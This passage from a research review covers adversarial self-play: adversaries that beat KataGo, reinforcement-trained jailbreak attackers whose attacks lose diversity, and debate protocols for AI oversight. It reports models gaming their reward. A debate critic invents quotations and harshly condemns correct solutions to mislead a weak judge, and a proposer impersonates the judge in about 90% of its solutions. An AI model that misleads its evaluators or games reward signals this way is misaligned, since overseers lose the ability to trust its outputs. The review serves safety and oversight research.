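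The better version also shows how misleading the current score can be. Over the run, the predators' score against living prey fell to about 0.25 by generation 150,000, but the same predators scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The prey had improved faster than the predators, which someone reading only the current score would have mistaken for the predators getting worse.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

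Go should be a favourable case for self-play because the rules decide the winner and the best programs are far stronger than people. On the spinning-top picture, cycles are rare at that level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting.

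KataGo beats professionals, the adversary beats KataGo, and amateurs easily beat the adversary, a cycle much like rock-paper-scissors. The adversary wins by steering the game into positions where KataGo misjudges the safety of a large ring-shaped group of its own stones. More search helped KataGo only partly, and it still lost 72% of its games against the adversary when it examined ten million positions per move. The same attack worked against other strong Go programs without further training.

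Wang and colleagues present this as evidence against the idea that real games become mostly transitive at high skill. It does count against a strict version, in which everyone on a higher level beats everyone below. But it may not contradict the sampling results, because Czarnecki and colleagues drew their players from general search programs and did not train any of them to beat one particular opponent. Such a sample could easily miss an adversary trained that way, and the missed opponents matter more than the typical ones to anyone overseeing an AI system.

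KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions that showed the weakness. Later networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the updated networks (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One exploited a larger ring and won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. Another found a quite different blind spot and beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 search steps, though more search reduced its success.

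Tseng and colleagues also ran the contest for nine rounds. In each round they first trained KataGo, which played 82% of its games against itself and the rest against the latest adversary. They then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. After the nine rounds, they played all the saved versions against each other. With modest search, each KataGo version usually beat all the earlier adversaries. The adversaries generally did well against all the earlier KataGo versions.

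That table shows no sign of cycling. Both sides made historical progress, in Simione and Nolfi's sense, and whoever ran the scheme might have taken that for success. But the last adversary still won 42% of its games against the last KataGo at 65,536 search steps, although its training had used only 26% as much computing power. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate adversary from outside the nine rounds. With less than 5% of the defender's computing power, it won 81% of its games at 512 search steps. At 4,096 steps it won only 4%, so the nine rounds had given some protection. A cross-play matrix can reveal a cycle among saved players, but these results show that a matrix without a cycle is weak evidence about play against new opponents.

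Most of the successful attacks still involved ring-shaped groups. One possible reason was that these programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might handle large rings badly. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 search steps. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports that a network combining both designs defends better against the ring attack than a purely convolutional one, so the design has some effect. But Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play itself. A program that only plays an opponent with the same strength and habits of judgement may have little reason to explore positions that both misjudge.

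KataGo's developer gives a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the post that announced these results. Ring-shaped groups are rare in self-play, so the network gets too little data to learn them well, and what it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over. There are enormously many possible ring positions, since rings vary in size, connections and what they enclose. An adversary will probably find one or two flaws in how the network handles rings, more or less by chance, and then keep exploiting those.

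## Checking whether the attacks have become alike

The adversary can expose only one kind of error even when the two sides are evenly matched and not cycling. GAN researchers call the corresponding fault *mode collapse*, in which the generator turns many different random inputs into the same output. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce a set of images that all show the same dog from different angles.

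Against a fixed discriminator, the generator's best strategy is to collapse and always produce the one image that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves this. It holds because the generator's score is an average over its outputs, and an average can't exceed the largest value in it. If the discriminator learns to reject that image, the generator can switch to another and collapse again. A discriminator that judges images one at a time can't detect that they are all the same, so *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) lets it compare several samples at once.

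An attacker that earns a reward for each successful attack is in much the same position as that generator.

### The first report from GRPO

Bullwinkel and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AdvGRPO, their method for training attackers and defenders with GRPO, tends to make the attacks alike. They trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker against a fixed GPT-4.1 for 200 steps. The attacker ended with a success rate of about 84%, but it used the same approach for nearly every request they inspected.

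They then tried two remedies that act on *token entropy*, a measure of how unpredictably a model chooses each next word or word fragment. The first, a bonus for unpredictability, raised the final entropy from 1.02 to 1.60 and lowered the success rate by about ten points. The attacks varied more, but mostly in superficial ways. A bonus 50% larger made the attacker incoherent. The second remedy, which rebalances each update to keep entropy steady, barely changed the success rate or the variety. A model can evidently keep varying its words without trying a different strategy.

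Bullwinkel and colleagues present the collapse as a problem for co-training, but the attackers in this comparison all trained against a fixed defender. They also didn't measure the untrained attacker, so the comparison shows that neither remedy restored much variety, but not how much was lost in training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that narrow attacks weakened their co-trained defender. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded against their best defender 4.7% of the time, the same as for a defender from a rival method called AdvGame. On a collection of jailbreaks unlike those in training, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time against their defender and 10.3% against AdvGame's. Narrow attacks are a plausible explanation, but the two methods also differ in other ways, including the learning algorithm. Bullwinkel and colleagues also use the defender saved when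 the attack reward levels off, because they expect that further training would only risk overfitting it to the attacker's few strategies.

### Measuring the spread of attacks

Tava's first study, from November 2026, provides the comparison with an untrained attacker. It uses an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is zero when the lists point in the same direction.

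The attacker writes eight attacks for each harmful request b, which gives 28 pairs if all eight are valid. Let d_b(u) be the average distance between these pairs after u attacker updates. *Attack diversity retention*, or ADR, is then

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where both sums run over the same requests and d_b(0) comes from the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means that training has preserved the original spread, and 0.75 means that a quarter of it has gone.

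For example, suppose there are two requests, and the untrained attacker's average distances are 0.24 for the first and 0.16 for the second. After training, they are 0.12 and 0.14. ADR is (0.12 + 0.14) / (0.24 + 0.16) = 0.65, so the attacker has lost 35% of its spread overall. The spread fell by half on the first request and by an eighth on the second. Requests that started with a wider spread count for more, because the formula adds the distances before dividing.

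ADR only compares attacks on the same request. An attacker that used the same eight varied approaches for every request would still score about 1, so the distance between attacks on different requests is worth measuring too.

### Success rises while variety falls

Tava co-trained an attacker, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with a much smaller defender, Phi-4-mini-instruct. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark, learned from the results by GRPO, and then repeated the process with new attacks. The defender then learned from up to 64 successful attacks to prefer a refusal over the harmful answer it had given. It also trained on harmless requests, to discourage blanket refusals. A classifier judged whether each attack succeeded, and the attacker was rewarded only for success.

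Tava ran this three times, for 12 rounds each, and measured ADR on 26 other requests. At the final checks, ADR was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. At the last checkpoint, the attacker's first attempt succeeded against the original defender on 73%, 58% and 81% of requests, up from 4% or less before training.

ADR fell unevenly. In one run, it rose to 1.41 after the first update and stayed above 1 for eight updates. In another, it reached 1.66 after the second update. Tava had set a criterion in advance: ADR and its whole 95% interval had to be below 0.75 while the attacks remained effective. No run met this at round 4 or 8, but all three did at round 12. Tava decided to stop there partly for budget reasons, but had already seen low values at update 22, so the intervals may be somewhat optimistic.

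The success rate doesn't reveal this fault, because an attacker can raise it by using fewer methods. Suppose an attacker divides its attempts equally between one method that works 60% of the time and nine that work 50% of the time. Its success rate is 51%. If it drops the nine weaker methods, its success rate rises to 60%, but the defender now gets practice against one method instead of ten. The share of requests broken by at least one of eight attacks doesn't reveal the fault either, because it reached 100% in all three runs.

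The check for disengagement would also have been reassuring. As the attacks became more alike, the share of GRPO groups with unequal rewards rose from 39% to 89%, so more of the attacks contributed to training.

Filtering out near-duplicates would have caught only part of the problem, since they made up between 13% and 21% of attacks by the last checkpoint, up from less than 5%. Automatic strategy labels were also ambiguous evidence of similarity. One label rose from 14% to 63% of successful attacks, but another had already accounted for 53% at the start, so the largest share grew by only 10 percentage points. In one run, the mix of labels became more balanced while attacks with the same label on the same request became more alike.

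Attack length complicates the measurement because longer texts tend to be closer together under this embedding model, even before training. The attacks grew to between 1.16 and 2.07 times their original length. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the final values rose to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. Their intervals stayed below 1 but extended above 0.75, so the evidence for some narrowing is stronger than the evidence for a loss of at least a quarter.

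### With a frozen defender or a slower attacker

The first study had no comparison runs, so it couldn't show whether co-training caused the decline. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) added these comparisons. One run repeated the co-training, another kept the defender frozen, and a third co-trained both models but halved the attacker's learning rate. All three used the same random seed and lasted 24 attacker updates, here called iterations.

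| | Co-trained | Frozen defender | Half learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR at iteration 12 | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| ADR at iteration 24 | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| First iteration with ADR below 0.75 | 16 | 10 | 19 |
| Attacks that beat the original defender, iteration 12 | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Attacks that beat the original defender, iteration 24 | 84% | 67% | 53% |

By iteration 24, the co-trained attacker had lost nearly as much variety as the one facing a frozen defender, and the difference of 0.033 was well within the uncertainty. At iteration 12, co-training had seemed to preserve most of the attacker's variety. At iteration 7, the co-trained attacker's ADR had risen to 1.138, so anyone who checked only then would have concluded that training was making the attacks more varied.

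The attacker trained at half the learning rate still produced varied attacks at iteration 12, mostly because it had learned so little. To allow for this, Tava also compared the runs at similar success rates. When 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.93 with co-training, 0.68 with the frozen defender and 0.75 with the halved learning rate. Each average comes from at most four checkpoints, but the slower attacker no longer looks the most varied, so lowering the learning rate mainly delays the loss of variety.

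The evidence comes from one run per condition, and sharing a seed did not make the runs match. The co-trained and frozen runs had identical settings until the first defender update, after iteration 2, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at that point. The co-trained run's ADR at iteration 12 was also unusually high compared with the three runs of the first study, which were at 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. The average over all four co-trained runs is 0.763. The frozen run is still well below that average, but using it reduces the gap from 0.395 to 0.267. Tava planned the iteration 12 analysis in advance but extended the runs after seeing it, so the convergence at iteration 24 is exploratory.

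### Six possible causes

Tava considered six places in the training loop where the narrowing might start.

In this set-up, the attacks narrowed about six iterations sooner when the defender was frozen than when it was updated, so defender updates were not necessary for the narrowing. This counts against a natural explanation, that the defender learns to refuse one kind of attack after another, which may leave the attacker few that work.

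Tava next rules out the selection of training data as an explanation. Each attacker update used at most 512 attacks, chosen at random from the roughly 1,170 to 1,490 that carried a signal. The selection could by chance have favoured one kind of attack, but the variety of the selected attacks was within 2% of that of all the valid attacks on the same requests.

A few very large updates could also have pushed the attacker into a narrow region. The half-rate run had only small updates and still lost 29.5% of its spread, so large updates can't be the main cause. They may have made the narrowing start earlier, since the run with the frozen defender had the largest early updates and narrowed first.

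The decline could be an artifact of the measurement. Adjusting for length raised the values at iteration 24 to 0.68 with co-training, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 at the half rate. Length therefore accounts for part of the decline, perhaps about half of it at the half rate. A second measure, based on shared three-word sequences, showed no comparable decline. But attacks on the same request shared very few such sequences even at the start, so that measure was already near its maximum and could hardly detect a change in strategy. All the ADR values come from a single embedding model, and another model might give different results.

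The last two candidates work together. Some attacks succeed more often than others, and rewarding the attacker only for success makes it produce more of the kinds that succeed more often. Tava found signs of both. At all 72 attacker updates in the first study, successful attacks were more similar to each other than valid attacks in general were. In the new runs, Tava matched each attack with the most similar one on the same request from the previous iteration. Over iterations 2 to 12, the new attack was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier one had succeeded, and this difference was nearly the same in all three runs.

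Attacks with an advantage of this kind can displace the others. In the co-trained run, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks over iterations 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over iterations 21 to 24. If all attacks count as a single group, the success rates roughly determine the pressure GRPO puts on each kind of attack.

| | Early, with 15% using the opening | Late, with 85% using it |
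|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the opening | 35% | 62% |
| Success rate of other attacks | 21% | 52% |
| Average advantage with the opening | +0.28 | +0.03 |
| Average advantage of other attacks | −0.05 | −0.17 |

Early on, training makes the common opening much more likely. Later, it mostly makes the alternatives less likely, even though they succeed more than half the time, because the average attack does slightly better. The advantages Tava recorded follow the same pattern. Attacks with the common opening averaged between +0.07 and +0.28 over iterations 9 to 14, and the others averaged between −0.12 and −0.18 over iterations 17 to 21.

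Nothing in this reward stops the process. If one kind of attack succeeds with probability a and another with a lower probability b, an attacker that uses the first for a share p of its attempts has an average success rate of

p·a + (1 − p)·b,

which keeps rising until p is 1. The best attacker uses the first kind alone, for the same reason that the best generator against a fixed discriminator makes only one image. The KL penalty pulls the attacker back towards its original variety, but Tava gave it a weight of only 0.005.

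This makes the success-only reward the main suspected cause, though Tava never changed the reward to test it and didn't measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the first study's runs, strategies over-represented among the winners did not reliably become more common in the next iteration (the correlations were 0.147, 0.085 and −0.009). The correlations were higher in the three new runs, at 0.65, 0.49 and 0.30. A direct test would be to add a reward for differences between attacks, which several other groups have already tried as a remedy.

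It is also unclear whether some attacks have an advantage because the defender has a real weakness or because the classifier judging the answers too readily labels certain ones harmful. In the second case, the attacker would be converging on the judge's mistakes, and the defender would be learning to fix errors it hadn't made. Tava used one judge and did not have people check its verdicts. Scoring the same attacks with a second judge would help separate the two explanations.

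### Whether co-training keeps attacks varied

Self-RedTeam, a method Liu and colleagues first published in June 2025, seems to give the opposite result. They report that attacks from self-play were 17.8% more diverse than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. When they had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics, the attacker with the fixed defender used one tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

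Both groups therefore find that a fixed defender leads to narrow attacks. The 17.8% figure doesn't conflict with Tava's results either, because it uses a different baseline. A co-trained attacker can be more diverse than one trained against a fixed defender and still be losing diversity itself. At iteration 12, Tava's co-trained attacker had lost 11% of its original diversity but was 80% more diverse than the attacker with a fixed defender. By iteration 24, it had lost 45% and was still 6% more diverse.

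Liu and colleagues' second claim, that diversity stayed high throughout self-play, is harder to reconcile with Tava's. The length of training may explain some of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues stopped after 200 of a planned 300 steps, and if Tava had stopped at iteration 12, the two would have agreed. But it is hard to compare how long the two experiments ran. Each of Tava's attacker updates contained about 64 small optimizer steps, but the experiments also used different learning rates and batch sizes and trained different shares of the model's weights.

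The measures differ as well. Liu and colleagues plot attacks written from 1,000 different seed prompts, so some of the spread comes from the seeds. They also reward the attacker for keeping harmful seeds harmful and harmless seeds harmless. ADR leaves out differences between requests. But the difference in measures can't be the whole explanation, because in Tava's co-trained run the average distance between attacks on different requests also fell, from 0.232 to 0.136.

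The strength of the defender may matter more. Co-training should keep attacks varied if the defender learns to stop whichever attack is most common, because the attacker then does better by switching. The defender hardly learned to do this in Tava's co-trained run. Late in training, more than four fifths of the attacks shared one opening, and they still beat the current defender 62% of the time. Each defender update was only about 12 optimizer steps, and attacks resembling earlier winners still had an advantage immediately after an update. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the defender came to give harmless answers nearly every time. Tava's experiment is therefore a fairly weak test of whether an adapting defender can prevent narrowing, and Tava acknowledges that training the defender more could give different results.

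But a strong defender also makes the comparison less fair, because the self-play attacker won less and less often while the attacker with the fixed defender kept winning. Tava's half-rate attacker had almost all of its variety at iteration 12, when only 16% of its attacks succeeded, so an attacker may stay varied partly because it hasn't found many attacks that work. The base model assigned much lower probability to the self-play attacks than to the other attacker's, so the self-play attacks did change considerably, but they weren't necessarily effective.

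Another result from Liu and colleagues suggests that co-training alone does not keep attacks diverse. Their models normally reason in private before they write an attack or an answer. Without this reasoning, self-play produced the least diverse attacks of all, less diverse even than those of the attacker with the fixed defender. To settle the disagreement, someone would need to run Self-RedTeam well beyond 200 steps, measure ADR against its untrained attacker, and compare it with the fixed-defender version at equal success rates.

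## Setting up debate so that the critic attacks real errors

An attacker whose methods have become similar still exposes a real weakness if the judge identifies its successes correctly. A critic in a debate can do worse, because it is rewarded for convincing the judge that there is an error, whether or not one exists.

### Who earns what

Recent experiments in debate training mostly use a *propose-critique-decide* protocol. A proposer writes a solution, a critic critiques it, and a judge decides whether the solution is correct. Longer versions let the proposer answer the critique, and some then give the critic a final reply. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the judge gives eight independent verdicts on each debate. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts serve as the reward. If a share r of the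 verdicts favours the proposer, the proposer receives r and the critic receives 1 − r. For example, if six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, the proposer receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25.

The judge stays frozen, and one model usually plays both other roles under different instructions. After training, the developer uses only the proposer's first answer. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, from the same Google DeepMind team, compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts. They would count the protocol as working even if the critic lied, as long as the proposer's solutions were right. But under this reward the critic gains as much from getting a correct solution rejected as from getting a wrong one rejected. The protocol therefore depends on real errors being easier to argue for than invented ones.

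Earlier experiments assigned each debater a side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, could read only the passages that the debaters quoted. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, the first significant gain of this kind. Training a lone "consultant" to persuade the same judge produced no such gain.

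However, the debaters' replies to each other seemed to contribute little. When the judge read speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. Single-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, did as well as two-turn debates. After training, the debaters quoted nearly twice as many words from the story, and that may have helped the judge more than any refutation. The experiment is good evidence that a judge benefits from seeing the case for both sides, but much weaker evidence that training teaches a model to find errors in another's work.

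When debaters are assigned sides, training also can't improve their answers. In propose-critique-decide, the proposer chooses its own answer, so training can make its answers more accurate. If both debaters chose freely, they would often give essentially the same answer and then argue about minor details.

### Harsh critiques of correct solutions

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a smaller training run from 2026, in which the critic learned to mislead the judge. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the judge was the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from the harder levels of MATH, a public collection of competition mathematics. The researchers compared two-turn and four-turn debates with two baselines. They expected accuracy to be lowest in *consultancy*, where the judge scored the proposal without hearing a critic, and highest when the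 reward came from the known answers.

The proposals became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate finished between the two baselines, as the researchers had hoped. When they repeated the experiment with a stronger judge, the same Qwen model as the debaters, the four curves were hard to tell apart. That judge could recognise correct solutions almost perfectly from the start, so a critic had little to add.

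But in the four-turn debates with the Llama judge, the judge's agreement with the true answers fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct proposals. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong, emotive language, for example by repeating that it was incomplete and fell short of a proper proof. The researchers call these *spurious critiques*. The critic also learned to agree with the proposal in its first turn and then call it incorrect in its last. The decline was slower and milder with the stronger judge.

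The researchers blame the reward, which gives the critic no reason to be honest, and the *last-mover advantage*. The critic speaks last in both versions, so nobody can correct a false claim in its final turn. They suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that a critique is spurious, and having both sides write their closing statements at the same time, without seeing each other's.

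Each fix leaves part of the problem unsolved. A proposer would gain by calling every critique spurious, so someone still has to decide which of these accusations are true, and a judge swayed by emotive language may be swayed by false accusations too. Simultaneous closing statements prevent either side from having the last word, but the critic still sees the whole solution before choosing its attack. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the incentive to persuade the judge as a basic tension in debate and proposes that the models work together to resolve their disagreements.

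The accuracy curves come from a single random seed, so the ranking of the protocols could be partly luck. The researchers also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts, and did not compare the results with a fixed critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the debaters could already solve most of these problems, and they think this is why the researchers capped each response at 768 tokens. The spurious critiques are firmer evidence than the ranking, since they appeared with both judges. A run of 100 steps cost roughly $250, so repeating the experiment with more seeds would be fairly cheap.

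### Why the proposals improved anyway

It may seem odd that a judge who rejects correct solutions can still train a better proposer. Suppose the proposer is right with probability p, and the judge accepts correct solutions with probability a and incorrect ones with probability b. The proposer's average reward is

p·a + (1 − p)·b,

which rises with p at the rate a − b. The proposer therefore gains from being right whenever the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones, even if it accepts few of either. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, likewise notes that the judge's accuracy need not rise, as long as its signal is informative on average.

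Some invented numbers show how far this can differ from the judge's accuracy, here with 70% of the solutions correct.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | a − b | Verdicts that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player misleads the judge | 90% | 30% | 0.60 | 84% | 0.61 |
| The critic misleads the judge | 30% | 5% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.27 |
| The proposer misleads the judge | 100% | 95% | 0.05 | 72% | 0.19 |

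In the second row, the judge is right no more often than a coin toss, yet the proposer has five times as much to gain from a correct solution as in the third row. The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which Kenton and colleagues use to measure the judge. If q is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts, it equals

MCC = (a − b) · √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))),

so it is zero when the judge accepts correct and incorrect solutions equally often.

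The proposer can therefore keep learning from a judge that the critic has partly misled, but only up to a point. As the critic gets better at having everything rejected, a and b both approach zero, and so does the difference between them, until the critic wins every round and the contest disengages.

### Limiting the critic's words

In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the critiques grew much longer, the judge tended to favour long texts, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that the accuracy of the solutions collapsed. The team then limited the visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any critique that ran over, but left the critic's private reasoning unlimited. This was enough to keep the game balanced.

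The main experiment trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two thirds of the problems. The proposer started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Training used the correct answers in only one comparison run.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
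|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the difference between the first row and the last. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate was better than the judge alone, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. There was also only one run with known answers, compared with three with the judge alone and four with a critic.

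The critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more than these two percentage points. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak, which is very useful to a developer who has no answer key and can't tell where the peak is.

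The critic's more effective critiques pointed out steps that the proposer had skipped or claims that it hadn't justified. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real, and rarely won a majority of the votes. One version of the instructions told the critic to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. By the end of training, it behaved exactly like a critic told to attack, because the reward had overridden the prompt.

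Word limits also have a drawback, since a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues expect critics to mislead the judge unless something restricts them, and they consider finding a less restrictive method an open problem.

A rebuttal from the proposer helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. With a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts stayed more accurate, and the proposer became nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. The rebuttal gave the proposer the last word, which it used partly to write in capital letters and make accusations of its own. A rebuttal did not help with the normal judge.

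The judge's quality may limit the critic more than the critic's own ability does. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained the critic using the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward depended on its own verdict, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers partial support. It studied debate without training and found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at classifying solutions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) found what its title states. It is therefore worth checking before a long training run, on problems with known answers, whether a good critique changes the judge's mind and a bad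 one doesn't.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycling by matching each player against opponents saved up to 5% of the run earlier or later. The proposer improved steadily until about 40% of the way through the run and the critic until about 25%, and no clear cycle appeared. However, opponents saved so close together wouldn't reveal a longer cycle.

### Adding a critic and then strengthening it

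A critic could help just by being present, or because training makes it better at finding the proposer's errors. Arcadia Alignment separated these two effects in 2026 by imitating training with *best-of-N selection*, which samples many outputs and keeps the one with the best score.

For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longest version, 20 rebuttals to each critique. That is about 52,500 model calls per question, at a cost of roughly $500. The questions covered programming, visual puzzles and proofs in the formal language Lean. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that Sonnet solved in more than 5% but no more than 60% of its attempts, to leave room for improvement. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored each debate by the probability it gave to "yes, this is correct" as opposed to "no".

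If a solution ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the probability that it is the best of n random draws with replacement is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 10 draws from 50 solutions, the top solution has an 18% chance of being selected, and the top five have a combined 65% chance. Increasing the number of draws, n, therefore simulates more training without changing the model.

The selection is nested because the proposer has to anticipate the critic. For each solution, the procedure first favours, with strength m, the critiques that lead to the lowest scores, and computes the solution's average score against them. It then favours, with strength n, the solutions with the highest averages. The experimenter can vary m and n separately, which is hard to do in a real training run.

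Suppose the judge gives a correct solution a score of 0.8 whatever the critic writes. It gives a wrong solution 0.9 after most critiques, but 0.1 after the one critique in ten that contains a counterexample. With a random critique, the wrong solution averages 0.82 and outscores the correct one. If the critic instead samples ten critiques and uses the one that lowers the score most, the wrong solution's average falls to 0.38 and the correct one scores higher. But suppose one critique in ten also misleads the judge into giving the correct solution 0.1. Against the stronger critic, the correct solution then averages 0.34, which is again below the wrong one. Strengthening the critic helps only if the critiques that most persuade the judge are usually true.

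Without a critic, selecting solutions to the programming questions raised their scores but made them less accurate. An ordinary critic removed this effect on the programming questions and reduced it on the Lean proofs. Strengthening the critic to the best of ten made almost no further difference to accuracy in any of the three areas. A rebuttal round improved accuracy on the programming questions and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs, and using selection to strengthen the rebuttals also made little difference. Results were similar on another 30 questions, chosen more randomly.

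On the programming questions with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed slightly better. To see whether this could be chance, Arcadia Alignment recomputed the difference many times from random resamples of the questions, solutions and critiques. The 95% confidence intervals were too wide to show whether the improvement was real. Stronger selection adds noise, because the result then depends on a few extreme critiques. Weaker selection is less noisy but can't change the ranking of the solutions much.

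Arcadia Alignment says it is still unclear whether strengthening the critic helps. The questions may have been too easy, or the proposer may not have been under enough pressure to find ways around the ordinary critic. Selection also works on one question at a time, so it can't reproduce a trick that a trained model learns on some problems and then uses on all of them.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger critic helped because it was better at finding a numerical counterexample. On another question, even the strongest critic failed to find a working counterexample, and making the critic stronger did harm.

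One of the successful critiques shows how little the judge may have checked. The program under attack had to calculate how many random steps it takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M. It used the formula

N·M·(N·M + N − 1).

For two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6. A weak critique also calculated 6 and reported a match, and the judge gave the program a score of 0.59. A strong critique calculated 4 and reported that the formula was wrong, and the score fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because the first step reaches one arm and every two further steps have an even chance of reaching the other, which adds four steps on average. The strong critique was right that the formula fails, but its own calculation was also wrong. A reward based on this judge's scores would reinforce the faulty calculation along with the correct conclusion.

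### Errors that neither debater can find

A critic may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to show where. In their 2020 post *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem, which arose in debates between people. A dishonest debater presents a long argument that contains a flaw, and needn't know where the flaw is. If exactly one of 100 steps is false and the critic can't tell which, challenging a random step finds the flaw only 1% of the time.

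This undermines *recursive debate*, in which the debaters repeatedly narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a review of a large code change. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value, then that one library call in it is to blame, and finally that the production system runs a different version of the library. A human judge can check the version without reading the rest of the code. But the method requires a reviewer who can find the faulty function.

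Anthropic (2023) considered letting a debate end undecided when neither side makes a complete and convincing case, so that the judge needn't rule on an argument that nobody has managed to explain. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs and found that debate did no better than the judge alone, although they weren't testing obfuscated arguments.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the critic's task. In *prover-estimator debate*, the critic becomes an estimator and no longer has to point to the flaw:

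1. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. That subclaim becomes the new topic, and the steps repeat until a person can judge the claim directly.

In the 100-step argument, one unknown step is false, so the estimator can give every step its correct probability of 99%. The prover then can't gain on average by disputing any of them. The estimator also doesn't have to accept the conclusion, because its probabilities imply one false step on average. If neither player can locate an error, the estimator wins.

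An honest prover can lose for the same reason. Suppose all 100 steps are true and the estimator still says 99% for each. Each estimate is only one percentage point too low, but together they leave room for the whole argument to fail. The protocol therefore works only for arguments with *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't overturn the conclusion. For example, a programmer could argue that some code works by offering 100 tests, at least 40 of which would have to be misleading for the conclusion to fail. If the estimator gives each test a 1% chance of being misleading, the expected number of misleading tests is 1, so the chance of 40 or more is at most 1 in 40, however the tests depend on one another.

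Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest prover with a stable argument wins against any estimator. Second, an honest estimator, which needs about as much computing power as the prover, wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol rejects some correct arguments in order to reject obfuscated ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that invalidated the main theorem, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

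The proof assumes that people answer the final, narrow questions correctly, so it does not protect against a critic that misleads the judge about those questions. It also describes the behavior of the best possible players, which training may not produce.

### A failed attempt with small models

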